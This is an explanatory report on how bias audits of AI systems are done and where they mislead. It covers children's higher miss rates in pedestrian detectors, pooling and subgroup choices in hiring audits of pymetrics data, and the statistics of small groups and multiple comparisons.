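Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the age and sex of 589 pedestrians in a standard set of urban photographs and compared published results from 33 detection methods. Of these, 27 missed a larger share of children than of adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average gap was 4 percentage points, or 7 for the 24 most accurate. (The paper gives these as "0.04" and "0.07 percentage points", but they are fractions.) The miss rate for women was about 1 point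 higher than for men, which was not statistically significant.

Only about 41 of the 589 pedestrians (7%) were children. Brandão's significance test for age gave a p-value of 0.043, but it compared results across methods that were all tested on the same children. The result is therefore better evidence that the methods did poorly on these children than that they would do poorly on children in general.

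Jie Zhang of King's College London and colleagues ran a much larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. The images had 16,070 labels for sex, 20,115 for age and 3,513 for skin tone. In the final version of their study, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. Every detector missed children more often, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

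Four of the eight were general object detectors, and the other four were built specifically for pedestrians. Averaging the published miss rates separately for each type gives very different pictures:

| Group | General detectors | Pedestrian detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9.3% | 38.2% |
| Children | 34.9% | 52.9% |
| Men | 7.0% | 33.6% |
| Women | 7.8% | 35.2% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 6.2% | 54.1% |
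| Darker-skinned people | 3.6% | 55.8% |

The general detectors had the larger gap between children and adults, 25.5 points against 14.8, but they missed far fewer children. Similarly, Brandão found that the most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the second most accurate method. A manufacturer that chose a detector only because it had the smallest gap could put more children at risk.

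### The skin tone gap that disappeared

Zhang's study first became known for a different result. In August 2023, King's College London announced in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) that detection was almost 20% more accurate for adults than for children and just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned than for dark-skinned people. The story spread widely, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classed the reported differences as a credible risk of injury or death in its incident monitor's entry, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023).

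In the final version, the gap between children and adults is about the same, but the skin tone gap has gone. The detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people. At night, their miss rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people, whereas the press release had also said that the bias against dark-skinned pedestrians grew in poor light.

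The researchers don't mention the earlier figure when they discuss the final version's limitations, so the reason for the change is unclear. The way they averaged the results can't fully explain it, because no detector in the final version has a gap against darker-skinned people of more than 3.4 points, and no average of such gaps could reach 7.5. The images, labels, scoring or detectors must have changed as well. The final version has 3,513 skin tone labels, the same number that Wilson and colleagues collected for their training images (2,724 lighter and 789 darker).

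The new average doesn't prove equal treatment either, because it combines a 2.5-point gap against lighter-skinned people in the general detectors with a 1.6-point gap against darker-skinned people in the pedestrian detectors. A car uses a particular detector, so an average over eight is of little use to its maker. The press release had attributed the bias to training images that contained too few dark-skinned people. That shortage may be real, but it can't explain a gap that no longer appears in the average.

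*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested DETR, a newer type of detector, on FACET, a collection of 32,000 photographs in which annotators rated people's skin on a ten-point scale. DETR detected the lightest-skinned people most often and the darkest-skinned least often, even when the researchers artificially darkened the images. Lighter-skinned people still had a general advantage when the test used 1,000 randomly chosen images for each skin tone.

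The researchers then kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, and DETR did better on darker-skinned people. They suggest that its performance depends on who else is in the picture. The filter may also have made the set of pictures less crowded, since it keeps every photograph of one person but few photographs of crowds. If people are harder to detect in crowds, and people with some skin tones appear in crowds more often, crowding could explain either result.

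### Size, distance, light and occlusion

On average, detectors missed children more often than adults in both Brandão's study and Zhang's, although six of the 33 methods Brandão tested did not. Zhang's team found that both missed pedestrians and children tended to have small bounding boxes. Size is therefore a likely cause, but the team didn't compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, so its results can't show how much of the 20-point gap size explains. Brandão counted only people who were fairly near the camera and mostly unobstructed, and found a much smaller gap. This would make sense if size and distance caused much of the larger gap, although the photographs and detectors also differed.

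Zhang's team also tested whether the shortage of children in the data could have distorted the result. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, and the gap in miss rates between children and adults hardly changed. This is expected, because a random sample of adults has about the same miss rate as the full group. The check shows that the adult figure is stable, but not whether detectors would find more children if developers trained them on more images of children.

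Lighting doesn't explain why the detectors missed more children than adults. On average, they missed 41.3% of children and 18.8% of adults by day, and 63.2% and 37.7% at night. The gap was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, both larger than the overall gap of 20.1. The overall gap is smaller because the published rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night-time images, so pooling day and night raised the adults' miss rate more than the children's. Whether darkness makes the disparity worse depends on the measure, since the difference between the two miss rates grew at night but their ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7.

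The detectors missed about 17% of both women and men by day, but 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six. Differences in clothing, height or distance from the camera could explain the gap, but the averages can't separate their effects.

Pathiraja and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to send a virtual car through the same town with one type of pedestrian at a time and five levels of fog. Sex and skin tone made little difference to detection, but the detection model DETR was consistently worse at detecting children. The skin tone result is weak because the researchers had only one virtual person for each tone, and clothes covered everything except the face and hands.

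DETR was less confident about children than adults among pedestrians farther from the car, but not among those close to it. This suggests that apparent size is a large part of the problem. However, the confidence figures cover only people DETR detected, so it may still have missed nearby children more often than nearby adults.

Occlusion, when something hides part of a person, can also greatly increase the miss rate. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured the increase when a particular joint was hidden, though they did not compare demographic groups. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for parts of the head. A parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child, so some of children's disadvantage on real streets probably comes from occlusion.

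Pose also affected miss rates. Detectors missed people in side view more often than people facing the car (by 3.0 points) or facing away (by 6.3). Misses in side view are especially important because the person is often crossing the road. People with their legs together, who were probably standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people who appeared to be walking. These patterns persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size doesn't explain them. If a detector misses one group more often, an auditor should check whether its members were photographed in harder poses.

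Even if size explained the whole gap in detection between children and adults, comparing them at equal size in the image would be a poor test of safety. A child about 13 metres away looks as tall as an adult 20 metres away. Detection might be equally reliable for both, but the car would have about seven metres less in which to stop for the child.

### Judging age and skin tone from a photograph

Group labels in these studies record annotators' judgments of how pedestrians look. Wilson and colleagues first tried labelling pedestrians of every size, but even the same annotator labelled the same image differently on different occasions. They then kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, such as 65 by 154, which left 4,979 people in the training images. They showed each person to three online workers and kept the label if at least two agreed that the person's skin was lighter or that it was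 darker. This left 3,513 people, almost 30% fewer.

Discarding people whose skin tone is unclear makes the labels more reliable, but the people who remain are probably also easier to detect. A difference in detection rates between skin tone groups measured on them may not hold for people who are far away at dusk. Poor light can also change how dark a person's skin looks, so lighting may affect both the group label and the chance of detection.

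Age is easier to judge from a distance than skin tone because annotators can use height and body shape, which is partly why Zhang's team had almost six times as many age labels as skin tone labels. Two annotators on that project worked independently and a third person settled disagreements, while Brandão did all of his labelling alone. Neither method rules out systematic errors. If annotators tend to label short or distant adults as children, the "child" group will include extra people who are hard to detect, and the measured gap will be too large. Labelling a tall teenager as an adult is a different problem, because Brandão defined a child as someone who hasn't reached puberty, which no one can determine from a street photograph.

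The number of children is still small. The miss rates Zhang's team published imply a total of 591, including 71 at night and about 20 in rain. Their finding that rain has little effect on the age gap is therefore much less certain than the gap itself.

### From a missed box to a collision

The studies above compared demographic groups only on how often detectors missed people. Several other things also have to go wrong before a car hits someone, so missing 44% of children in photographs doesn't mean that a car will hit 44% of the children in front of it.

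| Step | Evidence by group in these studies |
|---|---|
| The detector misses someone in one image | Measured for age, sex and skin tone |
| It keeps missing them as the car approaches | Not measured |
| Lidar and radar fail to make up for the miss | Not measured |
| The car misjudges what it has detected or where it is going | Not measured |
| The car brakes too late to avoid a collision | Not measured |

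A car's camera takes many images a second, so a detector usually has more than one chance to find a pedestrian. Suppose it misses 24% of adults and 44% of children in each image. If the misses were independent, it would miss 0.08% of adults (0.24⁵) and 1.6% of children (0.44⁵) in five consecutive images. The difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1.6, but the miss rate for children would go from less than twice the rate for adults to about 21 times that rate. Successive misses are not independent, however, because a parked van can hide the same child in all five images. If each person were either found every time or missed every time, the rates would stay at 24% and 44%. Only tests on video can show where a real system lies between these extremes.

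Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, doesn't need daylight and could compensate for many camera failures. Brandão notes that lidar data can also be biased, and a child is a smaller target for a laser too. Some automated vehicles rely on cameras alone, according to Pathiraja and colleagues.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Pathiraja and colleagues cite a report that the car's software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and that its predictions of where she would go kept changing. A benchmark that counted only missed detections would overlook these classification and prediction errors.

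Whether a car stops in time depends on how far away it recognises a person. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 18 metres to stop. If the car in the earlier example recognises people only once they look 100 pixels tall, it would first recognise an adult at 20 metres and stop two metres short. It would first recognise a child at 13 metres and hit them at about 30 km/h. Equal performance close to the car, as in the CARLA confidence results, may therefore not help, because the car may already be too close to stop. Pathiraja and colleagues used the simulated car only to collect images, so their study didn't test whether it would have braked in time.

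### Manufacturers' results and track tests

Outsiders can't easily fill in the missing steps because they rarely have access to a complete vehicle. Zhang said in the King's College London announcement that manufacturers don't release details of their detection software. No vehicle operator appears to have published detection results by age, sex or skin tone. Zhang was still "quite sure" that commercial systems have the same biases, because companies usually build on the same open-source software. That suspicion is reasonable for children but much weaker for skin tone, now that the original gap has disappeared. Companies also add their own training data and sensors, which could make the gaps smaller or larger.

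Track tests come closer to testing the whole system because they include the car's sensors, software and brakes, and show whether the car stops. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, tests automatic emergency braking by driving cars towards moving adult and child dummies. In one scenario, the child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. But a standard child dummy represents only one size of child, and a few set scenarios can't show how often a system misses children in general. The tests also cover driver-assistance features in ordinary cars, which may work differently from the software in a driverless taxi.

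Comparing a car's scores for the two dummies can also mislead if the child dummy appears from behind an obstacle and the adult dummy crosses in full view. A regulator deciding whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle, as Britain's rules provide for, could ask the manufacturer to run both dummies through every scenario, by day and at night, and to report the car's distance from the dummy when it first braked and its speed at any impact.

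## Choosing groups and pooling decisions in hiring audits

Hiring audits mostly compare selection rates. Before calculating them, the auditor chooses how finely to divide people into groups and which decisions to pool.

Suppose an employer uses the same screening software to hire drivers and cashiers, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
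|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Cashier | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The total passes the four-fifths rule perfectly even though each job fails it badly. A group B applicant for a cashier job gains nothing when the software selects group B applicants at a higher rate for driver jobs.

A total can also hide a gap that favors the same group in every job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of group A and 60% of group B for an easy job, and 40% and 20% for a hard one. If 50 people from group A and 150 from group B apply for the easy job, and 150 from group A and 50 from group B apply for the hard one, the employer selects 100 of the 200 applicants in each group. The totals match because more of group B's applicants chose the job with the higher selection rates.

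### Four million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of pooling in real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

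Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They assumed that employers rejected most of the other applicants without reading their applications, which is plausible since positions averaged about 2,400 applications.

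Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for each position in which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

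| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

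The significance test compares a group's selection rate, s, with that of the most selected group, s_top:

z = (s_top − s) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_top + 1/n) ]

Here n and n_top are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. Suppose a system recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 240 of 400 White applicants for a position. The impact ratio is 0.67 and z is 3.6, so the position shows adverse impact. If it recommends 4 of 10 and 24 of 40 instead, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.1, so the position doesn't show adverse impact.

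When researchers run hundreds of such tests, some differences will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. This reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The researchers point out that the uncorrected number still matters because a regulator may investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

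The published 10.62% is 82 of the 772 positions tested, out of 1,746 in total. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or about 490 each. Gaps reach statistical significance more easily in positions with many applicants, which helps explain why these 82, a tenth of the positions tested, received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Smaller positions may have had similar gaps that the test couldn't confirm.

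Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes the 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian applicants, but they are shares of applications. Among applicants, 30.7% of Black people and 18.5% of Asian people applied to at least one such position.

If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Dividing by the number of each group's applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants.

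Stanford HAI explains why pooling hides these gaps with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. In the data, only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, which suggests that dilution mattered more than cancellation. A 29-point gap in a quarter of Black applicants' applications shrinks to about 7 points when averaged over all of them, which is small enough to pass.

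Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it had no more than ten testable positions for either. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

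Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the study disputes only the question the company asked, not its arithmetic. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to his request for comment.

### Passing before release and failing in use

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2020 audit of how pymetrics tested its models for adverse impact before release. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university. The company tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players of its games, with equal shares from each demographic group. It released a model only if every impact ratio for race and for sex was at least 0.8 at two thresholds. The auditors tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the training data,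 and failed.

A model can pass such a test and still fail with real applicants because the ratio depends on who applies. Suppose a model recommends 70% of experienced people and 40% of recent graduates, whatever their race. If half of each racial group in the test population is experienced, the model recommends 55% of every group and the impact ratio is 1. Now suppose 80% of the White applicants for a position are experienced, but only 20% of the Black applicants are. The model recommends 64% of the White applicants and 46% of the Black applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.72.

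Wilson and colleagues identified two reasons the bias group might not resemble real applicants. It contained only people who had agreed to state their race and sex, and they had applied for other jobs at the company's earlier clients. The company matched the group to the position by language, whether people played on a phone or a computer, and occasionally region. It apparently did not match on experience or on how employers had recruited them.

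The test may also have been too easy to pass, since a model with a ratio of 0.81 had almost no margin for differences between the bias group and real applicants. The company also used the bias group to search for a model that passed, which tends to inflate the chosen model's ratio, though probably not by much with 10,000 people. The auditors did not assess the customised versions of the test that some clients had.

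The company said it would catch remaining problems by re-testing models every year on real applicants and replacing any model that failed. That was the right safeguard, but neither group of researchers checked how well it worked. An employer could also run a few hundred recent applications for the same job through a model before using it.

### The limits of the pymetrics data

The results come from one vendor, whose games differ from the résumé screening and language models that other employers use, and the latest data are from 2022. Applicants came from many countries, and London was the most common city, but the study used US racial categories and a US rule throughout. The study is therefore better evidence of how pooling can mislead than of how much adverse impact hiring software causes today.

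About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they could not count these applicants and had to leave out positions where too few applicants had a recorded race. They probably did underestimate the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race perform differently in the games from people who don't.

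The study also did not measure job performance, so it can't show whether the models rejected people who would have done well, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal.

### Counting rejections by person

An auditor can also add up decisions by applicant to find people whom the software rejects for every position they applied to. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, roughly the average, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

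Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to many employers relying on one vendor. The vendor kept applicants' game results on file for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications to several employers. The researchers also had the vendor score 939 people with 495 of its models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. But people applying to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

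For comparison, the researchers used an experiment by Kline and colleagues that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection everywhere was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. But this comparison is weak evidence against relying on one vendor, because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected more often than chance predicts even if every employer used different software.

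### When to add positions together

Testing every position separately also has drawbacks. Nearly a thousand of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, and an employer could avoid scrutiny by splitting one job into many small titles. When numbers are small, the EEOC's regulations allow evidence from a longer period, or from the same hiring procedure used the same way in similar circumstances elsewhere. The agency's proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the statistical case for pooling small numbers doesn't depend on those guidelines.

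Suppose 20 stores each recommend 4 of 10 Black applicants and 24 of 40 White applicants for the same job. The difference at each store is not statistically significant (z = 1.1), but the difference across all 20 stores is (z = 5.1). Pooling is reasonable here because the stores use the same model and threshold for the same work, and the gap favors White applicants at every store. Pooling applicants for a bank's analyst jobs with applicants for a factory's packing jobs, only because both groups played the same vendor's assessment games, would be much harder to justify.

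When the auditor does pool decisions, it is safer to calculate the gap within each position and then average the gaps. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard job, this gives 20 percentage points, while adding up the applicants gives zero. Averaging still hides the gaps for drivers and cashiers, which are 30 points in opposite directions and average to zero, so the auditor should also publish how much the gap varies between positions.

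Some gaps in selection rates result from an employer's efforts to widen its applicant pool. If a recruitment campaign attracts many less experienced applicants from one group, that group's selection rate can fall even though more of its members get jobs. Under the EEOC's regulations, a larger difference in selection rates may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. An auditor can check for this effect by comparing results from before and during the campaign.

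New York City's guidance for auditing hiring software appears to call for merging data from several employers, a practice Bommasani and colleagues argue against. A vendor's overall figure gives a buyer some information about the product as a whole, but it shouldn't replace a result for the job the buyer is filling.

### Dividing people by race and sex together

Choosing groups raises the same problem as choosing which jobs to pool. If "driver" and "cashier" in the first table become "women" and "men", the software selects 45% of each racial group and 45% of each sex. But it selects women from group B twice as often as women from group A, and does the reverse for men. An audit that compares races and sexes separately would miss this pattern, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering.

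The tests that pymetrics ran before release did not cover combinations of race and sex. Wilson and colleagues report that the company was interested in testing them, but that US regulators did not recognise them as protected groups. Choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators had not set could have exposed the company to a legal challenge, so the audit left these groups out.

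Bommasani and colleagues did test them, and at first sight the results look much worse for Black women than for Black applicants as a whole.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Average impact ratio across positions | Share of applications to positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black applicants | 52.5% | 0.84 | 25.9% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 0.80 | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 0.81 | 35.4% |
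| All White applicants | 58.3% | 0.96 | 0.8% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.91 | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 0.92 | 0.9% |

However, the software recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men overall, and the average impact ratio also fell for White women and White men. Much of the change probably comes from using a different comparison group. Suppose the software recommends 50% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for a position. The White applicants are half women and half men, and the software recommends 64% of the women and 56% of the men. If the auditor compares applicants by race alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.83, which passes. If the auditor also divides them by sex, White women become the comparison group because they have the highest selection rate, and the ratio drops to 0.78, although nothing has changed for Black applicants.

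The top selection rate tends to rise with the number of groups, partly because one small group is likely to do well by chance. An impact ratio for four groups is therefore not comparable with one for eight. To find out whether being both Black and a woman brings an extra disadvantage, an auditor should compare Black women directly with Black men and with White women in the same positions.

### Groups defined partly by conditions

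An auditor can also test combinations of demographic groups and the conditions in which people use a system. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested models that label faces as female or male, dividing photographs by race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. On the public UTKFace collection, one model was 92.3% accurate overall. Its accuracy fell to 86.6% in the worst single condition, the brightest images, and to 65.9% in the worst combination of personal characteristics and conditions.

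The 65.9% figure helps identify a group to investigate, but it is a poor estimate of the model's accuracy for that group. Aslam and colleagues excluded very small groups without stating the minimum size. The exact figure, 65.91%, would result from 29 correct answers out of 44. With a group that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 78%, and the lowest score among many groups tends to be low partly by chance. The researchers also estimated lighting from pixel brightness, which partly depends on skin colour.

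When the researchers retrained the model to give rarer groups more weight, the worst group's accuracy rose to 74.19%. No whole number of correct answers out of the original worst group's 44 gives that percentage, so the worst group after retraining was probably different. An auditor checking whether a fix worked should report accuracy for both the original group and the new worst one, preferably on new photographs.

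Testing combinations of group and condition is useful because a condition is often easier to change than a model. If a system fails mainly on older women in poor light, its operator can ask for another photograph. In game-based hiring, the condition might be the device. Wilson and colleagues note that people play some of the pymetrics games differently on phones and computers, and that the company adjusted for this across all players. An average adjustment could still be wrong for a particular group, so an auditor could compare results by race and device together. If a racial gap appeared only on phones, the employer could offer applicants a computer while the vendor corrected the scoring.

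## Small groups and many comparisons

A finding from a test set of thousands can depend on a few people. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, tested a model that predicts death in intensive care on 4,400 hospital stays, 494 of which ended in death. They divided the patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance into 30 groups, and the median group had five deaths. The model predicted 17 of the 18 deaths among Black women insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, but only two of the five among Black women in the "other" insurance category. The second group had 106 patients, but its detection rate of 40% is based only on the five who died, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77%.

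### How many true cases an audit needs

A miss rate is a share of the true cases, so adding people without the condition to a test doesn't make it more precise. If an audit measures a miss rate p on n true cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

With 100 cases and an observed miss rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 4% and 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

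A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate because it combines the sampling errors of both. In the earlier hospital example, the model missed 5 of 100 cases in group A and 15 of 100 in group B. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points. The hospital can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but it can't tell whether the gap is trivial or alarming.

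Auditors can work out in advance how many cases they need. The power of a test is its chance of finding a gap that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Finding a true difference between miss rates of 5% and 10% takes about 430 people with the condition in each group. If 10% of people have the condition, the test needs about 4,300 people per group, and if 2% have it, about 21,500. When a condition is rare, false alarm rates are easier to compare than miss rates because they are measured on the many people who don't have it.

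Running the same calculation backwards gives the minimum detectable gap, which is the smallest true gap that a test of a given size would detect with a stated probability. The table sets this probability, called power, at 80% and assumes a miss rate of 5% in the better-served group.

| True cases in each group | People in each group at a 10% base rate | Margin around a 10% miss rate | Minimum detectable gap |
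|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | ±8 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±6 points | 12 points |
| 430 | 4,300 | ±3 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ±2 points | 3 points |

Extra cases in the larger group hardly help. With 100 cases in the worse-served group and 10,000 in the other, the minimum detectable gap only falls from 12 points to 10. The figures also hold only if every case is a different person. Ten walks past a camera by one volunteer provide much less information than one walk each by ten volunteers.

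Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes. For example, if a system rejects half of all applicants, it will reject everyone in a group of four about 6% of the time by chance, so even total rejection would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### No gap found and no gap present

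*KAISEN* used simulated patients to study auditing methods. The average equalized odds difference between age groups was 0.11, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, so the minimum detectable gap was 0.33, and the test could easily have missed a gap three times as large as the one it measured. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group averaged three true cases, and the minimum detectable gap was 1.02, which is more than the largest possible gap of 1.

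*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating groups that are too small to test reliably as unresolved. In its simulations, an artificial gap of 0.15 was confirmed in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. If a group will never be large enough, auditors can look for other evidence of harm, such as which features the system uses and how they relate to group membership.

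An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap unless the data strongly suggest otherwise, so small tests are easier to pass. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor sets a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable gap, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large:

H₀: |gap| ≥ δ

The system passes only if the data rule out a gap larger than the tolerance, δ. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies between −δ and +δ. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, borrow this method from drug regulation and allow three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval is outside it, and otherwise receives "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

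Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and a system misses 10 of 100 cases in both groups. The measured gap is zero, but the 90% interval is about ±7 points, so the verdict is insufficient information. The audit would need about 620 cases per group to give a system with true miss rates of 10% in both groups an 80% chance of passing. The main drawback of equivalence testing is that a fair system can be delayed because the test was too small. Before release, it seems right to place this burden on the vendor, since the vendor can collect more data and the people the system will be used on can't.

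Auditors have to fix the tolerance, like the rest of the audit plan, before anyone sees the data, as *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) stresses. They should also check whether a test starts by assuming that the gap is within tolerance or that it is outside. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test that assumes the gap is within tolerance unless there is enough evidence that it isn't. This suits a regulator trying to prove a violation, but a small group will usually "pass" whether or not the gap is within tolerance. The National Physical Laboratory's favourable verdict on Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 has the same weakness.

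### Why the largest gap is usually exaggerated

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for every group, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people. If the auditor divides them into 5 equal groups, the best and worst groups will differ by about 3 percentage points on average, purely by chance. With 100 groups of 50, the average difference will be about 28 points. The worst group's score in an audit therefore reflects both how well the model serves that group and chance, and the effect of chance grows as the groups get smaller and more numerous.

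Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the largest difference and the largest ratio. A model can therefore appear to treat people less equally by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

For the variance between groups, they could calculate the size of the bias:

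expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

One remedy is to estimate the sampling variance of each group's result and subtract the average from the observed variance between groups. A confidence interval for this estimate needs a second correction, because the usual method, the bootstrap, adds more noise by resampling the data. In simulations with 100 groups that all performed equally well, none of the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero, while over 99% did with both corrections. On census data from 1994, an income model's detection rates appeared to differ significantly by race and by age, but after correction the intervals included zero.

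The corrected variance is a good guide to whether a model's performance varies between groups. It doesn't show which group has the problem, though, and one badly served group among 40 may hardly affect it.

### What the remedies cost

The gap between the two groups of Black women in the intensive-care data would be statistically significant if they were the only groups compared (p ≈ 0.02). But 30 groups make 435 pairs, and some pairs would differ that much even if the model performed equally well for every group.

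The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. If an auditor runs 30 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one false finding is 79%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each gap must be significant at about the 0.17% level. This makes real gaps harder to confirm. Finding the difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%, for example, takes about 870 cases per group instead of 430. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction from the pymetrics study is less strict because it allows a small share of false findings.

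Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right standard depends on what the auditor wants to claim. They use the looser standard for flagging a group and the stricter one for certifying it, because a wrong flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a wrong certificate leaves people with a system that fails them. In the COMPAS data, they looked for groups defined by race, sex and age whose false alarm rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the high false alarm rates were also concentrated in the young, which the original comparison by race had not shown.

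They also calculate simultaneous confidence bounds, which are meant to hold for every group at once:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
2. Calculate how far each group's gap in the new sample is from its gap in the original data, scaled for the size of the group.
3. Record the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat hundreds of times, and use the distance that only 5% of the samples exceed to set the margin for every group.

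Because the margin allows for the worst error in any group, the auditor can pick out the most striking result after seeing them all without invalidating its bound. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and young women. Allowing for the worst error widens the intervals, especially for small groups. The guarantee holds only in large samples. In simulations with 100 or 200 people, bounds that should have held for all groups 90% of the time did so only 81% to 87% of the time.

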